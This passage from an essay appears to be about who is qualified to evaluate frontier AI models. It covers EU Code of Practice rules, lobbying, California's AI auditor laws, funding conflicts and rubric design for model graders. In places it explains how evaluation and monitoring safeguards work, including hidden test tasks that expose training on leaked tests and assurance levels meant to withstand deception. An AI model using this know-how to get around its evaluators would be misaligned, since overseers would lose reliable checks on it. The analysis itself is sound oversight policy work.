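The AI Office could use Appendix 3.4 to check whether a provider is consistent, by comparing the CVs of the provider's team with those of outsiders. If the team qualifies through equivalent experience, the provider can't easily explain why an outsider needs a doctorate.

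The word "early" should also be strictly enforced. A call of 20 business days followed by an evaluation of 20 business days takes eight weeks, not counting the time needed to negotiate contracts and check security. A provider that opens its call eight weeks before release leaves no time to appoint the people who answer it.

The extra uncertainty is a weaker safeguard because the chapter doesn't specify how much to add. A provider that already considers its model very safe could acknowledge the uncertainty and still reach the same conclusion. Providers therefore benefit under the exemption from reading "qualified" narrowly, unless the AI Office is willing to challenge their account of who was qualified.

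A provider that wants a favorable report can also abuse the vague wording in the opposite way, by interpreting "significant" loosely and appointing a consultancy with little relevant experience. Tighter conditions would prevent this but make it more likely that nobody qualifies, so the AI Office has to check the evaluators that providers appoint as well as the cases where they appoint none.

### The dispute during drafting

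The first draft of the Code left evaluators' qualifications almost completely open. It called for independent testing by bodies such as the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. Later drafts led to an argument over whether external evaluation should be compulsory and who could do it.

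In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement from the think tank interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued that external evaluation should be compulsory unless a provider searches for four weeks and finds no qualified assessor. They compared testing one's own model to writing and grading one's own exam, and pointed out that EU law already involves third parties in checking syringes and boilers. They also argued that a firm requirement would give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market.

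Microsoft wanted external evaluation to be optional. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, shows that the company's German subsidiary sent the economics ministry papers on the second and third drafts. The February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to the time, computing power and "non-restrictive" access that providers would have to give external evaluators. It recommended alternatives after release, such as outside research and rewards for people who report faults.

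In its April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft argued that few experts could assess systemic risks from outside, and that nobody had yet established what makes such an assessment valid. It also objected to requiring detailed credentials for internal teams. It argued that requirements such as a doctorate favoured one kind of assessor without evidence that this kind assessed better, and that in a large company researchers may design a test that security engineers then run.

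The objection to credentials is sound, and it applies equally to the diabetes company's lawyers, but it doesn't support making external evaluation optional. If requiring a doctorate excludes capable people, accepting other evidence of competence would enlarge the pool and make a compulsory requirement easier to meet. The shortage of assessors better supports Microsoft's position, although that shortage depends partly on whether anyone has a reason to pay them.

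Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, made similar objections. It called the rules for setting up evaluation teams "highly prescriptive" and argued that lawmakers had already rejected compulsory external assessment when they negotiated the AI Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the safeguards in a later version of the Code were much weaker than in the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to "self-exclude" from external assessment.

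The final chapter is close to interface's proposal on the main point. It makes external evaluation the default, and its search period of 20 business days matches the proposed four weeks. But it omits Soder and Oueslati's request that the AI Office accredit evaluators, which would have taken the decision about who is qualified away from the provider. For internal teams, Microsoft got part of what it wanted, since a doctorate is only one of several examples in the final text.

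### How large the pool needs to be

In the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting state their assumption that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Suppose that 15 providers each release two models a year that need a full external evaluation. Each of the four risks would then require 30 evaluations a year. A team that spent 20 business days on each evaluation could complete about 12 a year, so three teams per risk would be just enough.

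In practice more would be needed, because providers often release models at similar times and no team works continuously. The number could also rise quickly. The chairs warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the law's training-compute threshold for presuming systemic risk, and they urged the Commission to keep the obligations focused on the most advanced ones. They also described an extremely tight market for technical experts willing to work in government. Regulators and external evaluators probably compete for many of the same people.

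But a dozen or two capable teams isn't an absurd target. If providers regularly reported that nobody was qualified, it would be reasonable to suspect that their requirements were too strict or their deadlines too short before concluding that such teams couldn't exist.

The public may not find out how often this happens. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers have to publish summaries of their safety reports only under limited conditions. The AI Office can therefore see much more of how providers use the exemption than outsiders can. According to the European Commission, the Office also chairs a taskforce that the signatories set up to help apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a natural place to agree on what "significant" expertise means.

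### A panel with no published qualifications

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI created a far more consequential grading job and published almost nothing about who could do it. Their agreement depended on when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (OpenAI, 2025).

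OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's verdict or the end of 2030, whichever came first. The two companies therefore had opposing financial interests in the verdict. But they hadn't said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Their private contract may have been more specific.

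Graders' qualifications are hard to write without a definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes press reports that an earlier agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Financial analysts could judge whether a system met that definition. The definition in OpenAI's charter would require people who can compare AI systems with human workers across most of the economy, and no small panel would know all those jobs.

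Kaplow's reasoning partly justifies the companies' silence. The companies expected the panel to decide one question, at an unknown date, about systems that didn't exist yet, so detailed qualifications might have been obsolete by the time anyone needed them. But the companies could have published the appointment procedure. In commercial arbitration, each side often names one member and those two choose a third. This works without anyone defining expertise in advance, because neither side can fill the panel with its friends.

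The panel has probably lost its purpose. In February 2026 the companies said that they had not changed the definition of AGI or the process for determining it. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which revenue payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) also interprets the amendment as ending the link between payments and AGI.

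The April announcement doesn't mention the panel or Microsoft's separate rights to research methods, and the panel's verdict might still affect those rights. For the payments and the exclusive licence, the companies replaced expert judgement with dates and terms that don't require it.

### What can be repaired

Most evaluators can't replace the judgement with a date, so they need requirements that work. One way is to make them indicative, as Appendix 3.4 does. The diabetes company could ask for "three completed clinical trials or equivalent experience" and give an example, such as two years of reviewing trials for a regulator. It could then accept people with equivalent experience that it didn't think to list.

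But somebody has to decide what is equivalent, which brings back some of the discretion that the precise wording removed. The company should give this decision to the outside adjudicator and have her record her reasons. Once she has accepted two years at a regulator for one candidate, she would need a good reason to reject the same experience for the next. Over time her decisions would form a more detailed rule that covers only cases that have come up.

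#### Requirements for the panel

Applying a requirement to the panel as a whole instead of to each member can greatly enlarge the pool, but it doesn't suit every requirement. Every grader has to decide whether an analysis handles dropouts correctly, so every grader needs trial experience. If two graders scored each analysis and only one of the ten graders had trial experience, that person would grade about a fifth of the analyses, and no one with trial experience would check how the rest handled dropouts. Only one person needs evaluation experience, because the company needs it mainly for training and supervision. That person also needs the authority to stop the grading when something goes wrong.

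#### Tests in place of credentials

Credentials matter less if candidates can prove their ability on gold items. If the company dropped its requirements for a doctorate and evaluation experience, its pool would be 300 people, and it could test them directly to find the good graders.

Testing every candidate would take too long. Twenty gold items at 45 minutes each take 15 hours, so testing all 300 candidates would take 4,500 hours, more than seven times as long as the whole grading job. The company should use a requirement that is quick to check, such as trial experience, to choose perhaps 20 candidates and test only those. A test also can't replace the requirements for independence and confidentiality.

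#### Stricter requirements where more is at stake

Suppose that 40 of the 200 trials involved serious side effects, where a wrong conclusion could harm patients. The three people who met all the lawyers' requirements could grade those analyses twice in 60 hours, or 20 hours each, plus time for the gold items. The wider pool could grade the other 160.

The Code makes a similar distinction between the lighter tests providers run during development, which don't have to meet the requirements of Appendix 3, and the full assessment, which requires qualified teams. Somebody who wants a quick result might move difficult cases into the easier tier. The diabetes company can prevent this by using the trials' original records to sort them into tiers before the system analyses them.

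#### Relaxing in a fixed order

An evaluator who relaxes the requirements after seeing the candidates can choose the change that admits a favourite. It should therefore decide the order before recruiting. If the company insists on starting with a doctorate, and only one in 20 eligible people accepts, its plan might look like this:

1. Recruit people with a doctorate, trial experience and no financial ties who are free this month, with one experienced evaluator for the whole panel. The pool is 150, which would yield seven or eight graders.
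2. If there are fewer than ten graders after 20 business days, drop the doctorate. The pool doubles to 300 and would yield about 15.
3. If there are still too few after another 20 business days, extend the deadline for the grading from one month to three.
4. If this fails too, report the vacancy and keep redoing the system's calculations.

The plan never relaxes the requirements for trial experience or independence, because the score couldn't support the company's claim without them. Writing the plan takes an hour or two, and the company may never need the later steps.

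The Code's exemption has no intermediate steps like these, so a provider that finds nobody adequately qualified can proceed without an external evaluator. The AI Office could ask the provider to try a longer search or a joint appointment first, for instance of a university biology group and an AI testing company. A pool can also be empty because nobody can check the work, and looser requirements would not help then.

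#### Reporting the vacancy

If the search fails, the evaluator should publish the requirements, the length of the search, the number of applicants and how many failed each condition. None of this needs to identify anyone. If 12 of 14 applicants failed because they had never tested a model of the same size, readers could judge whether that condition was reasonable. Other organisations would also learn which skills are in demand.

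An evaluator that has to report a vacancy may appoint somebody unsuitable to avoid the embarrassment, so it should publish the qualifications of the people it appoints in the same detail. It should also label the score to show who did the grading. If the company's own statisticians end up grading the 200 analyses, a result of 96 per cent should have a note next to it, wherever it is reported, saying that no independent grader took part.

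## Qualifying an outside evaluation organisation

Instead of recruiting graders itself, the diabetes company could pay an outside organisation to run the whole evaluation. The company could judge the organisation's competence partly by reading its grader specification. But even if competent staff got all 200 grades right, the evaluation could still mislead the company if the AI developer chose the trials, edited the report or cut off access too early.

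The company therefore has to ask about independence from the developer, control over publication, security, access to the system, and who can remove the organisation if it does the job badly.

### What to ask, and how to check the answers

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, has published detailed answers to most of these questions. Its principles extend AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. SecureBio belongs to the forum and helped write the standard.

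SecureBio sometimes accepts money from companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. Its public reports disclose any funding and other conflicts of interest. A client can check this kind of independence by reading the contract, including the terms on future work. A contract that pays $200,000 now and offers another $200,000 "if both parties are satisfied" makes half the money depend on pleasing the developer. The client should also ask what share of the organisation's income comes from that developer, because an organisation can risk losing 5 per cent of its income much more easily than 60 per cent.

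SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result for making them look bad. If SecureBio leaves something out, it says whether the omission materially affects the conclusions. A client can check the contract to see who has the final say over a report's text, and compare the organisation's past reports with what developers published about the same tests.

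The organisation must protect an unreleased model from theft, and protect its own tests from the developer, who could train the model on them. SecureBio forbids such training, withholds the solutions to its private tests and reports only overall scores, so a developer can't tell which tasks its model failed. It also keeps some tasks to itself. If a model scored 85 per cent on the tasks that others had seen and 60 per cent on equally hard hidden ones, a leak would probably explain the higher score. A client can ask for both kinds of score from earlier evaluations, and for an outside review of the organisation's computer security.

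To judge access, the client needs to know which version of the model the organisation tested, with what tools and for how long. SecureBio asks for a version close to the one the public will get, and for another without safety filters. Without the unfiltered version, a low score could mean either that the model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it refused to share it. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator gets shapes its entire method. The point is hard to dispute, although Fathom has a stake in the subject as a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI.

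SecureBio publishes corrections when it finds mistakes in its reports. Its principles don't cover disqualifying an evaluation organisation, which someone else has to decide anyway. A client can write grounds for dismissal into the contract, but that protects only that client. An organisation dismissed for careless work could start another evaluation the next week unless a regulator or professional body had the power to stop it.

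### Four days with Astra

AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation, with questions about access and conflicts of interest. SecureBio's answers for GPT-6 Astra show that a voluntary standard has little power over a developer. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before release, although AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ultimately got four business days.

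The disclosure is valuable because it shows readers that the evaluation was rushed, but SecureBio couldn't make OpenAI wait. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

Four days of access would be too short even for the diabetes company's simpler evaluation. Its ten graders need 30 hours each, or almost four working days, so they would finish just as access ended. The adjudicator would have settled few of the disagreements, and nobody could rerun an analysis to check whether a strange error was a fluke. The organisation should ask for access until the report is finished, not just until the system has produced its outputs.

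### Other voluntary guidance

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the developer's expertise. The purpose affects how much independence matters. Virologists hired because a developer has none may do better work by cooperating closely with its staff, but that closeness is a weakness if they are hired to confirm that its model is safe. The forum recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers to decide when they need one.

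The AI Assurance Levels, a scale from January 2026, describe how thorough an audit is. AAL-1 covers audits of a system over a limited period, and AAL-4 means continuous verification that should hold up even against deception. The levels assume that auditors see confidential information, because much of the evidence about a model's safety is too sensitive to publish. Before negotiating access, a client could use the scale to specify how much assurance it wants. Even the best evaluators could not support a claim near the top of the scale after a few days with one model.

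OpenAI's May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations is mostly about the quality of the tests. It covers how to reflect real use, measure whether safeguards work, and reproduce and document results. These are sensible things to ask an evaluator about, but an evaluator that does them all well could still depend on OpenAI for its next contract.

### Registration and licensing in California

A register records who works in a field, whereas a licence is required to do the work and shows that an authority has judged the holder competent. The two are easy to confuse in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes California as the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

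AB 1405 creates the register, and from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires an auditor to supply its name and contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must explain the basis for any claims the auditor makes about its accuracy, but this requirement doesn't apply to an auditor that makes none.

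The state doesn't test auditors' competence before registering them, but registered auditors may not audit their own work or take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship. Anyone who had a significant role in the subject of the audit while employed by the developer must wait 12 months before auditing it. The team as a whole must have the necessary skills, and the report must describe anything the auditor couldn't examine.

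SB 813 comes closer to licensing. It lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the developer's control. An IVO may charge the developer market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency still has to decide what "sufficient" means, the same problem the EU's Code of Practice has with "significant".

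But designation is voluntary, and an auditor can work without it. SB 813 expressly imposes no duty on developers to hire auditors, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could give the impression that it does.

It also offers developers little reward for volunteering. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against lawsuits over harm. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which legislators also dropped. Under the law as signed, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. Dropping the stronger protections was probably wise, since a near-guarantee of protection would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

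| | AB 1405 | SB 813 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Proposal |
| Type of control | Compulsory register | Voluntary designation | State licence |
| Does the state judge competence first? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must developers undergo an audit? | No | No | Yes |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The client | The client | Possibly the state |
| Grounds for removal | Breaking the law's rules | Poor standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, doubtful conduct or weak cybersecurity | Too little independence or expertise |

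Removal under AB 1405 starts with a complaint, which anyone can make through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, and must give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Auditors must not punish employees who report them. This protection matters because an employee who watched a manager soften a conclusion may be outsiders' only source of evidence. SB 813 leaves the agency to write its own procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

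AB 1405 may also leave out much of the work that evaluators do. It covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law, so an organisation that only tests whether a model can help design a virus might not have to register. An unregistered evaluator therefore isn't necessarily breaking the law. Registration also doesn't guarantee that an evaluator can test models well, and the registry has to carry a notice that registration isn't an endorsement by the state.

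Illinois has its own law on the most advanced models, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's legislation as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Developers can meet these duties without settling who is fit to check their claims.

### What California's experts recommended

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the agency to implement them faster. It must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives 1 December 2027 as the new deadline for the main work on the registry. In the order, Newsom also asked whether the law should go further, for instance by putting auditors on site at the largest developers.

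The agency consulted four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. The resulting report came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

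The report also recommends licensing auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licence of an organisation without enough independence or technical expertise. The report suggests that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose their own auditors. One aim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), is to ensure that auditors assess risks accurately and don't just produce "regulatory theater".

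None of this is law. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the recommendations go to a legislature that returns on 7 December 2026. He supports the plan and would go further in places. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, but legislators could still drop the licensing or the assignment of auditors, as they dropped the legal protections from SB 813.

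### Evaluators inside the developer's offices

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators at Anthropic with access similar to that of employees. NPR describes the partnership as the first of its kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has expressed interest in a similar arrangement. At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, though the pledge doesn't require companies to embed one.

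Embedding evaluators at the developer could solve much of the access problem. They could follow a model through training, ask an engineer about an odd result and learn of an incident before the developer had written its official account. SecureBio could do little of that in four days. But evaluators who work alongside the developer's staff every day may find it harder to write a damaging report about them, and may start hoping for a job there. AB 1405 bars individual auditors from negotiating for such a job during an audit. Rotating the evaluators every few months would also help, though each new person would need time to learn how the company works.

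Accenture has a more obvious conflict, because it also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. A report that damaged confidence in those tools could hurt Accenture's sales. NPR found that the two companies' press releases didn't address this. If the work were a covered audit under AB 1405, the state would have to decide whether the relationship could reasonably be expected to impair Accenture's judgement. It would be reasonable to demand at least that the evaluators' pay and promotion not depend on the part of Accenture that sells AI services.

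California's order included a question about on-site auditors, but the governor's list of main recommendations includes no requirement for them. The list does include continuing third-party oversight, which could mean embedded staff or regular visits.

### Who pays, and who lets the evaluator back in

Most evaluators of unreleased models depend on developers for access, and some also for money. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers keep working with them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she wonders what they avoid saying so that they can get access again.

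Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them and could switch to whichever agency gave the best rating, so an agency that was too strict lost customers.

The comparison with bond ratings is a good warning, although it isn't exact. Bond sellers needed ratings because many investors wouldn't buy without them, whereas a developer in California can release a model without an audit. A developer unhappy with its auditor may therefore hire nobody instead of a more lenient auditor. If California made audits compulsory but let developers choose the auditor, their position would be closer to that of bond sellers, and they could have a stronger incentive to shop around for leniency.

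Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund and that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the first contributors. It describes the charitable donations that evaluators now rely on as unpredictable and too small.

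A fund looks affordable with invented numbers. The earlier estimate of 15 providers, each releasing two models a year, with four risks to test per model, implies 120 evaluations a year. At $500,000 each, they would cost $60 million, or $4 million per provider. Deciding who spends the money is harder. If the developers' own forum chose the evaluators, an organisation could still lose work for being strict, and it would lose it with every developer at once.

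Pooled money also wouldn't stop evaluators from depending on developers for access. METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models encourage it to stay on good terms with them. A developer that couldn't cut an evaluator's fee could still refuse to let it test the next model. California's idea of having officials assign evaluations would address this more directly, if developers had to give the assigned organisation adequate access.

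More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for several groups to test each model, with the same access as the developer's own safety staff and full control over what they write. A group that softened its findings would risk embarrassment if another group reported the problem. This works only if the groups don't all fear that the developer will cut off their access.

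#### The case for licences

Licensing could give auditors a reason to be strict. At the moment, an auditor may lose a client over a harsh report but face no penalty for a soft one. The incentives would be more balanced if an auditor could lose its licence for writing a soft report. California's recommendations also argue that a system of credentialed auditors for catastrophic risks would make it easier to test models for other harms later.

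But the state has to notice the soft reports. SB 813 requires each IVO to report annually on its methods, governance and funding, but not on how often its conclusions proved right. Suppose the state had a second organisation repeat 10 per cent of all evaluations, chosen at random, and that a repeat always exposed a soft report. An IVO that softened five reports would have a 41 per cent chance of being caught, since 1 − 0.9⁵ is 0.41. Without such checks, its chance of losing the licence would depend on whether an employee complained or a model caused visible harm.

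Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations often do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that this can make deeper changes harder. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests done just for show. Both could be right, depending on what the law measures. A law that counts completed audits will probably lead to superficial ones. Rewarding auditors for finding planted or previously known faults would make it harder for organisations to pass by doing the minimum.

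### How much independence a small field can afford

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of their staff know people at the companies they test. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such employees. Robin Bloomfield, founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, argues that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

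Only the developer can give the access needed to test an unreleased model, so a ban on receiving anything of value from the developer would exclude everyone who could test it. Rules about personal ties can exclude almost as many.

Suppose there are 36 organisations, nine for each of the four risks. Each has 12 staff, and each staff member independently has a 10 per cent chance of a close tie to a particular developer. If the rules exclude any organisation with even one such tie, each organisation has a 0.9¹², or 28 per cent, chance of qualifying to test that developer's models. On average, between two and three organisations per risk would qualify.

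If each organisation again has a 30 per cent chance of being free in time, the chance that none of the nine can test the model is 4 per cent without the rule and 45 per cent with it. In Europe, a developer whose search failed could proceed without an external evaluator, so the strict rule would often lead to no external evaluation instead of a slightly compromised one.

A rule against ties to the developer does far less damage if it applies only to the people on the job than if it applies to everyone in the organisation. An organisation with 12 staff could almost always find four without ties to a given developer and assign the others to different work. The 12-month rule in AB 1405 likewise bars an individual from an audit but not the whole organisation. But a director with close friends at the developer might still edit the report, so the rule has to cover everyone who can change the conclusions,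 even if they ran no tests.

Money is harder to isolate because everyone in an organisation depends on the same income. Limiting the share from any one developer would be more practical than banning developer funding entirely. With a 20 per cent limit, an organisation would need at least five sources of income and could afford to lose one. A new organisation with a single client couldn't meet this limit, so the state might give it two or three years to comply and require it to publish the current share in every report.

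Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, points out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also evaluate models, so the field could grow. A university biology department, for example, may have no ties to any AI company but also no experience of getting a model to perform at its best. Its staff could design and grade the biology tasks while an experienced evaluator ran the model, and each could publish an account of the other's work.

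## Writing rubrics for people and for models

The diabetes company needs a rubric whether it recruits its own graders or pays an outside organisation. Its ten statisticians need 600 hours to grade one set of 200 analyses, and they would have to grade a new set whenever the developer updated the system, so the company may want a model to do some of the grading. A rubric that works for the statisticians probably won't work for a model, because the statisticians rely on a lot that the rubric leaves out.

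### What an expert can fill in

"Missing data are handled appropriately" is a good criterion for a grader who is a biostatistician. She knows that most of the missing data are readings from patients who dropped out, and that the right method depends on why they left. She also knows that two missing readings hardly matter in a trial of 400 patients, and she understands what worries the company, so she won't fail an analysis over a gap that couldn't change the conclusion. If she meets an unfamiliar method, she can look it up or ask the adjudicator.

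A recent model may match her knowledge of missing data. But unless the rubric covers it, the model has no information about how strict the company wants to be or which faults the company cares about. When a word is ambiguous, the model rarely responds with a question. It uses one interpretation and may apply it to every output. If one of the ten statisticians misunderstands the criterion, 40 of the 400 grades are affected, whereas a model's misinterpretation could affect the grading of all 200 analyses.

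A rubric for a model has to define words such as "appropriately", explain the purpose of the evaluation and cover cases where a criterion doesn't apply. People need some of this too, but they can learn it in training sessions. They also need a rubric short enough to remember, whereas a model can work from several pages of definitions.

Even an explicit requirement may not be enough. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes an AI Security Institute test from before February 2025, which used models that are now long out of date. The models wrote instructions for genetically modifying a petunia, and a model grader scored them against an expert's rubric. Human experts then regraded a small sample of the instructions that the grader had judged workable, and downgraded more than 70 per cent of the sample.

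The experts kept closely to the rubric rather than applying a standard of their own. It required each plan to name its vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. Many plans mentioned only a generic vector, and the model grader tended to accept this. Pencharz and colleagues suggest that the rubric author delete the requirement if the name doesn't matter, and otherwise state in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong.

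### One criterion rewritten as four checks

The company could turn its criterion about missing data into four yes/no checks for a model:

1. Does the report state how many patients in each group have no final blood-sugar reading, and why?
2. Does the main analysis include all the patients in the trial, even those who stopped taking the drug?
3. Does the main analysis fill in the missing readings by multiple imputation?
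4. Does the report repeat the analysis on the assumption that patients who dropped out did worse than the others?

Multiple imputation replaces each missing reading with several plausible values, analyses each completed dataset and combines the results. A model could answer these questions fairly consistently, and they would catch an analysis that ignored the dropouts.

Now suppose the system uses a mixed model for repeated measures. This method estimates the drug's effect from all the readings patients gave before they left, without filling in the missing ones. It relies on much the same assumption about the missing readings as multiple imputation, and statisticians often use it in diabetes trials. The biostatistician would pass the analysis, but a model applying the checks would fail it for not using imputation.

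This could change the outcome of the evaluation. Suppose 196 of the 200 analyses are sound, and 30 of those use a mixed model. A grader that wrongly failed those 30 but made no other mistakes would pass only 166, or 83 per cent. The company would then reject a system whose true rate, 98 per cent, is above its 95 per cent threshold.

The checks can also pass an unsound analysis. For example, the system might meet the wording of the check, but not its purpose, by repeating its analysis on the assumption that the dropouts did worse by an amount too small to change the result.

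A better version of the check on imputation would be:

> Does the main analysis use a method that accounts for the patients who dropped out? Multiple imputation and a mixed model for repeated measures are both acceptable. Answer "no" if the analysis leaves these patients out without a good reason. If the report uses any other method and explains why, answer "cannot tell". If no final readings are missing, answer "does not apply".

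This is an indicative criterion, like the qualifications for evaluation teams in the EU's Code of Practice. The adjudicator reviews every "cannot tell", and the company can add any method she accepts to the list. The phrase "a good reason" is still vague, so the company should add examples of good and bad reasons after seeing how a model interprets it.

### Starting points for the other choices

The company also has to decide how to arrange the criteria and what else to give the grader. These are reasonable starting points, although some have much better evidence than others.

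| Choice | Expert graders | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| One overall judgement or many criteria | A few broad criteria and an overall judgement | Separate criteria from an expert, which a program combines |
| Levels or yes/no | Described levels for quality, yes/no for facts | The same, with stricter definitions |
| Sample answers | Several close to the line between pass and fail | The same, after testing whether they help |
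| Reference answer | For checking figures quickly | For anything the model might get wrong by itself |
| Weights and negative points | Few enough to remember | As many as needed, if a program does the sums |
| One call or several | Does not apply | One call for a strong model, perhaps several for a small one |
| Evidence | A short reason for the grade | An exact quotation before each verdict |
| "Cannot tell" | Ask the adjudicator | Allow the answer and pass the item to a person |

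### One judgement or many criteria

Separate criteria should make grading easier, since each is simpler to judge than whether a whole analysis is sound. They also show where graders disagree. In HealthBench, OpenAI could compare the model grader's verdict on a criterion with a physician's. If both had given only an overall score, a difference between their scores would have been much harder to explain.

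But splitting a judgement can also make the grades worse. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, the RAND study that compared model graders with experts, tested five methods:

- Single rubric: the model receives the whole rubric in one call and returns one score.
- Rewritten rubric: a model first expands the rubric with detailed rules, examples and a role for the grader to play.
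- List of items: the model judges each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the points.
- Decomposition: another model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm sets their weights.
- Optimised prompt: software searches for the instructions and examples that give the smallest error on practice answers.

The graders scored work that experts had already graded: school essays, answers to specialised biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The table gives the average gap between GPT-4.1's grades and the experts', as a percentage of the grading scale. Dashes mark unreported combinations.

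| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| List of items | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Decomposition | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
| Optimised prompt | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |

On the essays, GPT-4.1 performed almost the same with the original, rewritten and decomposed rubrics. On the harmful requests, it performed far better with the original. The experts had judged only whether a model complied with each request. The decomposed rubric split this question into nine subcriteria, which may have led GPT-4.1 to give partial credit where the experts answered yes or no.

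The study's main claim, that the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, is based on comparing GPT-4.1 and similar models with weaker model graders that also used the single rubric. The reduction therefore measures the advantage of a stronger model, and only the table compares the methods.

The results are also a poor guide to criteria that experts write themselves. Dev and colleagues used a model to do the splitting and 85 artificial answers to set the weights. They suspect that these weights and the optimised prompts fitted those answers too closely. On the DNA orders, four of the five models had exactly the same error with the optimised prompt, which suggests that they gave almost every record the same grade.

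#### One call or several

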